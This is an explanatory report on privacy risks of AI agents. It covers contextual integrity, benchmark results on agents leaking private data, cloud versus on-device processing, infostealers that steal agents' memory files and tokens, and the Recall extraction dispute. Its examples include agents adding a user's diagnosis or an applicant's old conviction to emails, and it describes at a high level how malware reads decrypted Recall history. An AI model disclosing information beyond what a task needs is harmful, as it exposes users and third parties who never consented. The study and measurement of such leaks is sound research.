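Whether an agent may pass on a fact depends partly on who receives it. The hotel may need to know about the fridge, and the user's doctor needs to know about the diabetes, so sorting facts into "secret" and "not secret" isn't enough. A better test comes from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, which treats privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. To judge a flow, we have to know the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

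Suppose a user asks an agent to email their manager that they will miss Thursday's meeting. While checking the time, the agent reads a letter from the clinic and adds the reason for the absence to its draft.

| Element | The clinic's letter | The agent's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The user, through the agent |
| Recipient | The user | The manager |
| Subject | The user | The user |
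| Type of information | Diagnosis and appointment time | Absence on Thursday, and the diagnosis |
| Condition of transfer | Medical confidentiality | The manager needs to plan the meeting |

The diagnosis belongs in the first column, not the second, because the manager can plan the meeting without it. This holds even though the subject is the same and every word is true. If the user had asked the agent to explain the illness, the condition of transfer would be different and the same draft would be acceptable.

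To apply the theory, someone has to decide what the norms are, and people disagree. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, had a human annotator review 157 items that their test treated as private. The annotator agreed on 94% but thought, for example, that hotel staff might reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, found that telling a model to follow general privacy norms does not capture what individual users want. One user tells colleagues about her IVF treatment, while another has not told her sister. An agent that doesn't know its user's preference should leave the information out or ask.

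A harder disagreement is over whether an agent can violate privacy just by reading data. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) applies the five elements of contextual integrity to every step of a task, from the user's instruction to the agent's searches, the results it gets back and its final message. In this analysis, a calendar tool that returns a fertility appointment when the agent searched for meetings has already violated contextual integrity, even if the agent never mentions the appointment. A fair objection is that no person has learned anything at that point. This objection is strongest for a local agent that keeps no record, and much weaker when the search result goes to a company's server or into a memory file, where somebody else may read it.

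### How often agents disclose what a task did not need

Earlier tests looked mainly at the end of the task. PrivacyLens (Shao et al., 2024) uses 493 scenarios to check whether an agent's final action reveals something it shouldn't, for example by telling a manager about a job-search meeting. The model is given the earlier steps, so it never chooses what to look up.

Ngong and colleagues let the model carry out the whole task. Their 62 scenarios concern a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can reach her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, she asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill, and its searches turn up fertility appointments and emails about IVF. The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI (the GPT-4o family, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and Anthropic (Claude Haiku, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). The final output leaked private information in 24% to 40% of scenarios, depending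 on the model. When the researchers counted violations at every step, 82% to 94% of scenarios had at least one.

The second range needs some care because the researchers wrote the instructions and planted the sensitive items where a careless agent would find them, and because the results depend heavily on the method of counting. For GPT-5, a model acting as judge found violations in 82% of scenarios, while a keyword search found them in 53%. Most violations arose because Emma's instruction contained too much information or a tool returned too much, which suggests that limiting what tools return would help. A calendar tool that returned only free and busy times, for example, would have kept Emma's appointments from the model.

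Some systems divide a task among several agents, which creates more places for data to spread. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, all now old, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company work: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A typical scenario had 29 private details, of which the task needed three. Final outputs leaked private data in 27% of runs, and messages between agents leaked it in 69%. In 42% of runs, private data spread inside the system but did not appear in the final output, so checking only that output would have missed the leak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, with leaks in 3% of final outputs and 28% of internal messages. Mistral Large had the highest, at 48% and 96%. Half the scenarios included an attack, but the rates were nearly the same without one.

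Some of these internal messages are more worrying than others. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a strict rule that each agent should see only what its part of the task requires, and they distinguish exposure inside a system from actual harm. For someone at home, a message between two components on the same laptop matters less than one sent to an agent run by another company. Dividing the work among several agents even seemed to reduce leaks in the final output, where a single agent leaked in 43% of runs.

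The odds example points to a weakness in any test or filter that judges messages one by one. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) instead estimates how much an observer's best guess at a secret would improve given everything an agent has released so far. It measures this in bits, and each bit doubles the probability that the guess is right. The paper set a limit of four bits, a sixteenfold improvement, and found that four existing defences that keep no running total exceeded it in 16% to 53% of runs. On long tasks, most of them crossed the limit between the 18th and 24th steps, because they kept approving new details that each looked harmless.

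OCELOT, Xie and Li's own defence, keeps a running total and can replace a detail with a vaguer one when the total gets too high. A fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-9B model labels the details, and a separate program with fixed rules sets how much each one adds to the total and decides whether to release it. Two other models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, served as the observer. OCELOT never exceeded the limit in 22,585 runs, and it completed 89% to 93% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An older defence, CaMeL, also stayed within the limit, but it refused so much that it completed only 49% to 67%.

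The guarantee covers only the estimated costs. Adding the costs of separate details assumes the details are independent, so Xie and Li assign a joint cost to pairs they know are dependent. An observer with private knowledge could still learn more than the estimate allows. For example, Marta may need only one clue because she has known the user for years.

Newer models still disclose too much. Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Calendar, WhatsApp and Booking.

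| Model | Agent software | Leaked on the first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | Google ADK | 87.3% | 95.1% |
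| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Google ADK | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google ADK | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

In these stress tests, the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand on its own, and kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw had already leaked information. The percentages therefore compare agents under these conditions and don't predict how often agents will leak information in ordinary emails. The agents were otherwise competent, completing at least 93% of the tasks. The choice of software also affected leak rates, with Claude Opus 5 leaking about a third more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

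On average, the agents disclosed 17% of the credit-card details and 29% of the US social security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Calendars leaked more information than any other application, and WhatsApp was the most likely destination. The models seem to have learned which kinds of data look secret, but not to consider adequately who will receive them. An agent that reads a calendar, books a hotel and messages a friend, as on the Lyon trip, therefore handles the data that these models protected worst.

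### Follow the data off the device

The user's data reaches more parties than the people who receive the agent's messages. An agent that relies on a cloud model has to send it the request and whatever calendar entries, emails or screenshots the model needs to choose the next step. Xie and Li count each of these transfers as a release, just like sending a passenger's name to an airline. A long task may involve dozens of them.

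Private-cloud systems, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute, aim to process a request without letting the operator read it. Users don't have to rely entirely on the companies' word. Apple documents a research environment for inspecting the system, Ernst & Young examined how Apple controls the provisioning of its servers, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's design. These checks concern whether the servers isolate the data, but as Chung and Badhe point out, good isolation does not establish that the task justified sending the data. If the agent includes the clinic's letter in a request about train times, a private cloud keeps the operator from reading the letter, but the model can still put it in the reply.

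Data can also leave the device by routes the user doesn't notice. A feature that normally runs on the device may fall back to a cloud model when a request is too difficult. Telemetry, the usage and error data that software sends to its maker, may include pieces of the material the agent was working on. Chung and Badhe propose that an evaluator record, for each route, where the data goes, what kind of data it is, whether the user gets a notice, and how long the recipient says it will keep the data.

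Connected tools also receive data, often more than they need. Xie and Li note, for example, that an airline needs a date of birth to issue a ticket, but a flight-search service does not. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents passed unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. A tool's operator may also learn about the user from the pattern of requests. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You* (2026) tests this by having a model fill in a user's whole profile from the requests, their results and their order. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) warns that if an agent edits a shared calendar entry immediately after opening a confidential email, an observer may be able to guess from the timing what the email said, though its experiments did not cover this case.

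Once a company stores the data, its staff or an intruder may be able to read it, and a court can order the company to hand it over or to keep it despite a promise to delete it. In May 2025, the US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would normally have deleted, including those of people who had nothing to do with the case. An agent's logs could be more revealing than a chatbot's, because they may contain mail and messages that the user never chose to paste in. Before granting access, a user may want to find out how long the provider keeps requests and whether deletion also covers summaries, embeddings and backups.

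### What on-device processing settles, and what it leaves open

Running the model on the device removes several of these recipients. If the clinic's letter never reaches a model provider, the provider can't log it, train on it, lose it in a break-in or give it to a court. The user doesn't have to trust a retention policy or the design of a distant server, and can partly check that the model runs locally by seeing whether the feature works without a network connection. An attacker who wants a million people's mail would have to break into a million devices instead of one service. Local processing also benefits the user's correspondents, who never had a chance to accept or refuse the provider's terms.

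No private cloud can fully match the privacy of local processing, because its operator has to convince users that the remote machines are running the software it describes. A journalist who mainly fears a legal demand to the provider, or a patient who doesn't want a technology company to hold their medical mail, may choose an agent for its local processing alone.

However, running the model locally changes only where the computing happens. A local model can add the diagnosis to the manager's email as easily as a cloud model can. The leaks that Huang and colleagues measured were in the replies, so moving the model onto the user's laptop would not have prevented them. A local agent still has to contact the hotel to make the booking. It may also keep its memory file and index on the device, where malware or a partner at the unlocked screen might reach them. A court or the police can also demand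 the device.

Local models also have to be small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and smaller models may leak more private information in their outputs. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini leaked in 41% of final outputs and the larger GPT-4o in 17%. This is weak evidence, since neither is a phone model and the two leaked about equally in messages between agents. If a local agent and a cloud agent are equally likely to leak information in their outputs, the local one is better for privacy. If the local agent leaks more, the user must decide whether they are more worried about the cloud provider or the people they write to.

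### People who never agreed

Only the user sees the permission prompts, but much of what the agent reads comes from other people. The user's mail and calendar can include other people's messages, the names of everyone in a meeting and a colleague's account of her divorce. The agent can summarise, store and combine this material just as it does the user's own data. For example, it could work out from three messages that the sender is looking for a new job. The sender would have no setting to prevent this and probably wouldn't know it had happened.

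Contextual integrity handles such cases well because it distinguishes the person the information is about from the person who sends it. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email a manager an update on several job applicants. The agent, GPT-6 Astra running on OpenAI's software, finds a background check in which one applicant disclosed a minor criminal conviction from 2017, and includes this in the email. The coordinator is allowed to see the record, but the manager is entitled only to a summary of the applicant's status and qualifications. The applicant, who has the most to lose, takes no part in the exchange.

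The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people like the applicant some protection. An employer needs a lawful basis for using personal data and may use only the data its purpose requires. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a user who lets an agent read Marta's messages to plan a trip is probably exempt. A company that processes the messages on the user's behalf can't rely on that exemption.

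Data-protection authorities began to address agents directly in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published an expert report it had commissioned on privacy risks in large language models. The report's worked examples include an assistant that manages travel and schedules. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published its early views on agentic AI. It warned that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly, that agents might use more data than necessary or accidentally infer health and other specially protected information, and that personal assistants concentrate a great deal of personal information. It also said that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. Neither document is binding, but both treat combining data as a risk in its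 own right.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that current agents are worst at following the law where it is most general. They linked each protected item in their tests to a legal provision and compared how often the agents violated each provision. The agents violated the GDPR's broad rules on lawful, authorised and secure processing more often than its specific rule on health, religion and similar categories. The violation rate was highest for the US law on student records. These results are a model's judgments about invented cases, not legal findings, but they match the earlier pattern in which agents protected card numbers but disclosed booking details.

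One way to protect correspondents is to let an app's developer keep agents out. In their Chaos Communication Congress talk, Whittaker and Tiwari call for operating systems to let developers mark an app as sensitive, which would block agents from it by default. They also want users to be able to grant or refuse access for each app. The developer's setting would protect Marta better, because it would apply on every phone with the app, including those of friends who have never thought about the issue. It would be less convenient for the user, who would have to type the arrival time themselves.

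## Protect stored context from malware

Malware on a device can take an agent's stored context, including copies whose originals the user has since deleted.

Infostealers already collect a great deal from people who have never used an agent. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes how StealC, which criminals rent as a service, takes data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, messaging apps, email programs and gaming platforms. An agent's stored context adds a record that may cover months and that the agent's software has already indexed or summarised. Tokens that open the user's accounts are often stored nearby. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín, who leads threat research at the security software vendor Gen Digital, argues that the danger lies in thieves getting both access and context from an agent's folders.

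For example, once the user has booked the Lyon trip, a stolen session token might let a thief into their mail. The thief could learn from the agent's memory file which hotel the user booked, which bank they use and when they will be away. The thief could then pose as the hotel and, on the evening the user arrives, send a convincing message about a failed payment.

Thieves can also use AI to organise stolen data. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes malware that has an AI model rank a victim's assets by value. A ready-made summary may therefore save a thief less work than it once would have, but months of stored history remain just as valuable.

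### How Microsoft rebuilt Recall

Microsoft's Recall is the best-documented attempt to protect a screen history. On 20 May 2024, Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ PCs that run it. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, and its first design stored the results in an unencrypted database. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that an attacker could extract the database's contents and released a tool, TotalRecall, that did so. Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

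That month, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* promised "just in time" decryption, meaning that Recall would decrypt snapshots only after the user had signed in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft described the full redesign in September, in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024).

In the new design, Recall stays off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts the search index and each snapshot, with a separate key for every snapshot. A security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the keys, and only code inside an enclave can use them. The enclave is an area of memory that a layer beneath Windows isolates from everything else on the machine, including administrators and the Windows kernel.

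The user signs in with Windows Hello to search. The enclave then decrypts the relevant data, runs the search and passes the results to Recall's interface. The authorisation times out, and Recall limits the rate of requests. A PIN works only as a fallback after the user has set up Recall with a face or fingerprint.

David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told Windows Central (2024) that "even administrative users" could not see data in the enclave. He told SecurityWeek that the redesign of Recall should minimise the risk of malware targeting the screenshots. Microsoft's security team spent months attacking the new design, and an outside firm also tested it. Microsoft released Recall in April 2025.

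The redesign fixed the original problem. An infostealer that copies Recall's files now gets encrypted data and can't copy the keys.

### What malware could still take

In 2026, Hagenah released a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. It needs no administrator rights or Windows kernel flaw, but it has to run on the PC under the user's own account, as some malware does. Its access then depends on whether the user has signed in to Recall.

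| State of Recall | What Hagenah's tool could do |
|---|---|
| The user has not signed in to Recall | Take a recent snapshot, read some metadata and delete Recall's data |
| The user has signed in through Windows Hello | Take decrypted screenshots, extracted text and metadata from the whole history |

Sources differ slightly on the first row. iTnews refers to screenshots, but Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws* mentions only the latest cached snapshot. The ability to delete also matters, because an intruder could remove evidence that a forensic examiner would need.

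The weakness Hagenah describes is in the program that displays Recall's timeline. The program runs outside the enclave, receives content after decryption, and has little to protect it from other programs that the same user runs. Hagenah did not break the encryption or get into the enclave, which he calls "rock solid".

He sent Microsoft a full report, with source code, on 6 March 2026. Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April, concluding that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". It later told The Verge that the tool's access did "not represent a bypass of a security boundary", as quoted in ppb1701's *The Zombie That Won't Stay Dead*. Microsoft also pointed to the time limit on each authorisation and the restrictions on repeated requests, which should limit what a malicious program can take.

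Hagenah disputes this. According to TechSpot, he says his tool can get past the time limit and keep reading. He wants Microsoft to secure the route by which data leaves the enclave, including the program that displays it.

### Whether Recall promised to resist such malware

Apart from the time limit, the two sides agree on almost all the technical facts. They disagree about whether Recall was supposed to protect against malware already running as the user.

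Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft. Any app that a signed-in user runs, malicious or not, can access that user's data. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* suggests that a complete fix would probably require rebuilding the foundations of Windows.

Microsoft's description of the redesign supports this position. Microsoft lists Recall's user interface as an untrusted component outside the enclave and acknowledges that Recall must release whatever the user asks for. It promises only to "restrict" and "limit" what malware can do.

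But the same description gives readers good reason to expect more. Microsoft wrote that the enclave protects data from "malware or attackers operating on the machine", and that expiring authorisations restrict malware "trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication". Hagenah's tool does this by waiting for the user to sign in and then taking the data. Microsoft's post also ends with a commitment to security "against even the most sophisticated attacks".

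When Microsoft closed the case, it cited its earlier statement that processes outside the enclave "never directly receive access to snapshots or encryption keys". In the same sentence of the original post, Microsoft added that those processes do receive data from the enclave after authorisation. The statement is accurate, but users are still exposed if malware collects the data at that point.

Microsoft seems right that Hagenah crossed no boundary it had documented, but he seems right that Microsoft presented Recall as resistant to waiting malware and that Recall resists such malware poorly. The limits of Windows don't fully explain this weakness. Microsoft gave the service that saves and retrieves snapshots, which also runs outside the enclave, the same protection that Windows gives antivirus software. Microsoft evidently expected attacks there and could do something about them.

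If the display program were protected in a similar way, malware could still capture whatever is on the screen, but it would get only the snapshots the user chose to view instead of the entire history.

### How much a screen history adds to a theft

Even without Recall, malware running under the user's account can read documents, steal browser sessions and record the screen from the moment it arrives. With Recall, it can also obtain screen content saved before it arrived. If malware runs for two days on a PC that holds 90 days of history, it could obtain up to 92 days of screen content instead of two.

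How much a screen history adds to the damage from malware depends on what else the user keeps. Someone who never deletes mail and saves every document would lose most of the same material even without a screen history. The added risk is greatest for people who try not to keep records, such as a lawyer who reads a client's file on a remote server, or two friends who use disappearing messages. Their screen history may hold the only copy of that material on the device.

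The redesign also makes the theft slower. Many infostealers copy what they can find and send it off, but most of the Recall data they took this way would be useless to them. To get the whole history, malware has to stay on the PC until the user opens Recall. Opening it every hour gives malware far more opportunities than opening it twice a year, though someone who uses it that rarely may have reason to turn it off.

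### An infostealer takes an agent's memory

Many agents keep their stored context in ordinary files, without protection like Recall's enclave. In February 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had infected the computer of someone who used the open-source agent OpenClaw and copied their files.

| What the thief took | What Hudson Rock saw in it | What Hudson Rock inferred |
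|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The victim's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and an access token | A thief could impersonate the victim's software, or connect to the agent remotely if it accepted outside connections |
| Device keys | The private key that identifies the victim's device | A thief could sign messages as that device, and perhaps reach encrypted logs or connected cloud services |
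| Instructions and memory files | Instructions to be "bold" in reading, organising and learning | The memory probably held daily activity, private messages and calendar events |

The first two inferences follow fairly directly from what tokens and keys are for, although the remote connection depends on how the victim had set up the agent. The third is weaker because Hudson Rock deduced the memory files' likely contents from the agent's instructions and did not publish the actual contents. Its own AI system assessed the stolen files and concluded that an attacker could use them to take over the victim's digital identity, but Hudson Rock did not report that anyone had used the token, the keys or the memories.

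The malware had no component made for OpenClaw. It used a general routine that searches for sensitive file types and certain folder names, and Hudson Rock says it picked up the agent's files by accident. But Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of those folder names, so the theft may have been less accidental than the firm says. In The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the firm predicted that criminals would soon build modules for such agents.

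### Infostealers that look for agents

That prediction came true within months, mainly for coding agents. In May 2026, *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) described a campaign that used 88 web domains to imitate Claude Code and other developer tools, and called its malware the first infostealer built specifically to take keys from AI coding assistants. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported that in October Symantec found a change in Aoki, an infostealer that had previously ignored AI files. It now took session data for ChatGPT and Claude, as well as tokens for Cursor, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Copilot in Windows. A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found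 similar malware called Aokigahara. The names and targets are so close that the two may be the same program.

Gen Digital found the same change across many kinds of infostealer. CallbackBeaver added Claude and Cursor to its targets, and the company saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days. That figure counts copies of the malware, so it doesn't show how many people were reached. Over three months, Gen Digital also detected Amatera and Remus, two other infostealers that target AI tools, among tens of thousands of its Windows customers. Rubín cautions that the Amatera and Remus figures count detections, not successful infections, and may overlap.

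Many infostealers receive their list of target folders and file types from a server, so an operator can easily add an agent's folder and start collecting its data from computers that are already infected. It would be unwise, then, to treat an agent as safe because no known infostealer targets it yet.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses data stolen from 5,871 infected machines. A criminal vendor gave the data away on 2 August 2026 to attract customers. The table shows some of the session tokens that Okta, which sells sign-in services, found in it.

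| Provider | Machines with a token | Tokens | Unexpired on 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 |

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens. This is true only because one Google login opens all of Google's services, including Gmail and its AI products. Infostealers would have taken those tokens anyway. Anthropic's tokens, a better sign of AI use, appeared on about 7% of the machines. OpenAI is missing from Okta's table because its tokens use a different format. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens in that format, most of them from OpenAI, and thieves may be able to use such tokens without decrypting them. It also found 24 working keys for AI services. An unexpired token may still fail if the provider has ended the session or blocks logins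 from unfamiliar places.

So far, thieves seem to want these accounts mainly for computing power. Arntz (2026) reports in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* that Anthropic warned some Claude users that criminals had stolen their login sessions and used up their allowances. The company signed those users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded charges it could identify as unauthorised. It had no reason to think that the malware came through Claude. There is much less evidence that thieves have exploited what agents remembered about people. That misuse would also be harder to detect, because a victim may notice a used-up allowance but has little chance of tracing a well-informed scam to a memory file.

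Agents can also introduce malware through add-ons and plugins. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that criminals had published harmful add-ons for OpenClaw, two of which installed infostealers on Macs. According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), attackers took over the release process for a plugin that extends OpenClaw's memory in September and used it to distribute malware that stole passwords and keys. Users who had installed the genuine plugin could get the malicious version as an update.

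### Memory files that other programs can read

A product can protect the data it collects better than the summaries it makes from that data. The first version of OpenAI's screen-based memory, a preview called Chronicle, took screenshots on a Mac and used them to write memories for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the software deleted screenshots older than six hours while it was running. The memories were unencrypted text files that stayed on the Mac.

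Its replacement, Computer History, arrived on 13 August 2026 and is off by default. It records clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of saving screenshots, according to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*. In tests cited by Kaspersky's *Dear diary*, two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 of these events. ChatGPT periodically sends them to OpenAI's servers, which turn them into summaries such as a note that the user answered a colleague's email about delivery dates.

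The Mac keeps the raw events for at most 48 hours, in a protected area that other apps can't open without permission. The summaries are stored outside that area, unencrypted, until the user deletes them. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* reports OpenAI's warning that other programs running under the same account may be able to read the summaries. An attacker who gains access a month later can therefore still read a summary of what the user did, even though the raw events are gone.

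Plain text lets users open the files, see what the agent has recorded and correct it, but OpenAI could offer that through the app. It has made a similar change before. Neowin's *OpenAI's ChatGPT app on macOS was storing all conversations in plain text* reports that in 2024 the Mac app stored conversations in plain text outside the protected area, and that OpenAI encrypted them after someone pointed this out.

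Encryption helps only if malware can't get the key. Rubín warns that an infostealer may still get the data if the key is stored next to the database, or if the application unlocks everything for any program running as the user. Browsers have already had this problem. Google introduced stronger encryption for Chrome's sensitive data in 2024, but infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

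### What a victim can take back

Users can cancel some of what an infostealer takes, but they can't make a thief forget what they have read.

| Store | What it exposes | How far back it goes | Obstacle for same-user malware | Can the victim cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen history, as in Recall | Almost anything that appeared on the screen | As long as the user's settings allow | Strong encryption until the user signs in to Recall | No |
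| Memory files, as in OpenClaw or Computer History | Summaries of work, plans and contacts | Often until the user deletes them | Often none | No |
| Browser profile | Saved passwords, sessions and browsing history | Often months or years | Encryption that infostealers have learned to get around | Passwords and sessions, but not the history |
| Tokens and keys | Use of an account, and sometimes of services connected to it | Not a record in themselves, but they may open old mail or files | Depends on where the app stores them | Yes, if the victim notices in time |

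Tokens are the most urgent loss because a thief can use them immediately, without a password or a code from the user's phone. Rubín advises people whose computers have been infected to use a clean device to end their sessions with AI services, replace the keys that their agents' connectors use, and check what their stored conversations might have revealed. Changing browser passwords isn't enough, because a stolen session may keep working.

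Developers can make stolen tokens less useful by giving them short lifetimes and narrow permissions. They can also store tokens in the operating system's protected credential store instead of a plain file. A newer method, Device Bound Session Credentials, ties a session to one device, so a copied token won't work on the thief's computer. Chrome has supported this method on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to support it too. The method presumably would not stop malware from using the session on the victim's computer.

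None of this helps once malware has stolen the history, so the best protection is to keep as little in it as possible.

### Keep less, for less time

The simplest control is a retention limit. Recall lets users set how long it keeps snapshots and how much disk space they may occupy. In the earlier example, if the history were limited to seven days instead of 90, malware active for two days could take nine days of screen content instead of 92. The benefit is much smaller if the limit covers only the originals and the summaries remain, as in Computer History. A user who clears old snapshots also has to trust that the system deletes the index entries made from them, which an evaluator can test.

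Exclusions stop the software from recording some material. Recall never saves private browsing in supported browsers, and users can exclude particular apps and websites. Computer History has similar exclusion lists and doesn't read masked password fields. Kaspersky, which sells security software, advises users to exclude private messaging and finance apps, and to check at least twice a week for anything they forgot to exclude.

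Such lists miss anything the user forgets to add, such as a new banking app or a clinic's website they are visiting for the first time. Computer History can instead record only the apps and sites the user names. This is safer because anything the user forgets stays out of the record, though the agent will know less about their work.

Automatic filters are meant to recognise sensitive content wherever it appears. *PerceptFence* (2026) notes that Recall's first version had none. The current filter looks for passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers. It uses the technology behind a Microsoft product for protecting companies' confidential information. *PerceptFence* describes the filter as opt-in, but Microsoft says it is on by default once the user has turned on Recall.

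Microsoft claims only that the filter "helps reduce" how much of this material Recall stores and gives no figure for how much gets through, so users should assume that some card numbers and passwords will end up in the history. OpenAI's *Memories* similarly states that Codex removes secrets from the memories it writes.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave most private information in place. Software can recognise a card number by its fixed format, but it can't use format to find a message about a divorce, or a series of hospital appointments and parking payments that could reveal an illness. Stolen card numbers are also among the easier leaks to fix, because a bank can issue a new card.

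Microsoft is testing Context Vault, a Windows memory app codenamed Project Pantheon that doesn't record the screen continuously. It stores only what the user chooses to add, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, and users have to install it from the Microsoft Store. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, presents it as a different approach from Recall, but Microsoft does not seem to be abandoning Recall. In November 2026, a German news item, *Windows 11* (2026), reported that the company apparently planned to offer Recall more widely after making some changes.

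A store that users fill themselves would avoid the worst feature of a screen history, its collection of things nobody decided to keep. The clinic's website would be in it only if the user had saved it. Such a store would be less useful, because people often want to find something they didn't know they would need. It would also still need strong protection, since the few things a person saves for an AI system may be the ones a thief most wants.

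## Assess other people who can use or inspect the device

People who share a device, know its PIN or have some authority over it can read an agent's stored context without malware. In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues call such a person a "UI-bound adversary", meaning an authorised user who does harm through the ordinary buttons and menus. They spoke to 39 women in New York who had survived abuse by a partner and 50 professionals there who help survivors. Many of the attacks they heard about took little technical skill. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) warns that security designers, who tend to picture criminals breaking in from outside, may leave such people out of their threat models because their attacks take so little skill.

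How much more an agent lets other people see depends on how they access the device. A housemate with a separate account, a partner at an unlocked laptop, a relative who knows the PIN and a company administrator all face different barriers.

### One question instead of an evening's search

Anyone who picks up another person's unlocked phone can already read a great deal, but it takes time. They have to guess which app to open and scroll through months of messages before the owner returns. In a commentary on Recall, the technology site OSnews argues that browser history and similar records already exist, but are harder to make sense of than Recall's record and easier for the owner to clean up or temporarily hide.

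An agent removes most of the work of searching through someone's device. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall users can search their saved screens in ordinary language. An agent with wider access can also draw on mail, messages and the calendar. Someone who suspects that their partner is planning to leave could ask one question and get a summary of the partner's flat viewings and emails to a solicitor.

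The answer may also include deleted material that a manual search would miss, such as an old message or a page the user has removed from the browser's history. Excluding a website gives only partial protection. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* warns that parts of an excluded site can still appear in snapshots, for example in a background tab or the browser's history list, so a woman who excludes a helpline's website could still leave its name in a snapshot.

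An agent's inferences about the device's owner are dangerous even when they are false. A jealous partner who reads that the owner is probably seeing someone else can't tell how reliable the inference is, and may not care. One participant told Freed and colleagues that her partner smashed her phone whenever he suspected her of cheating.

A co-user can also have the agent act in the owner's name. Abusers impersonated their victims long before agents existed, as Freed and colleagues found, but an agent could cancel a clinic appointment or write to the owner's sister in seconds, from the owner's own accounts. Approval prompts don't prevent this, because whoever is sitting at the computer can approve. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, can send email, schedule meetings and manage files. It asks for approval, or hands back control, before it pays for anything or messages anyone, according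 to the forum tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*. Microsoft also wants an agent's actions to be distinguishable from the user's. A log that made this distinction could show that the agent sent a message, but not who gave the instruction.

### Separate accounts on one computer

Separate accounts give people who share a computer the best protection from one another, and an agent changes this arrangement less than any other. File permissions still apply, and Microsoft states that other users of a PC cannot get the keys that decrypt Recall's snapshots. The remaining risks come from settings and folders shared by all accounts.

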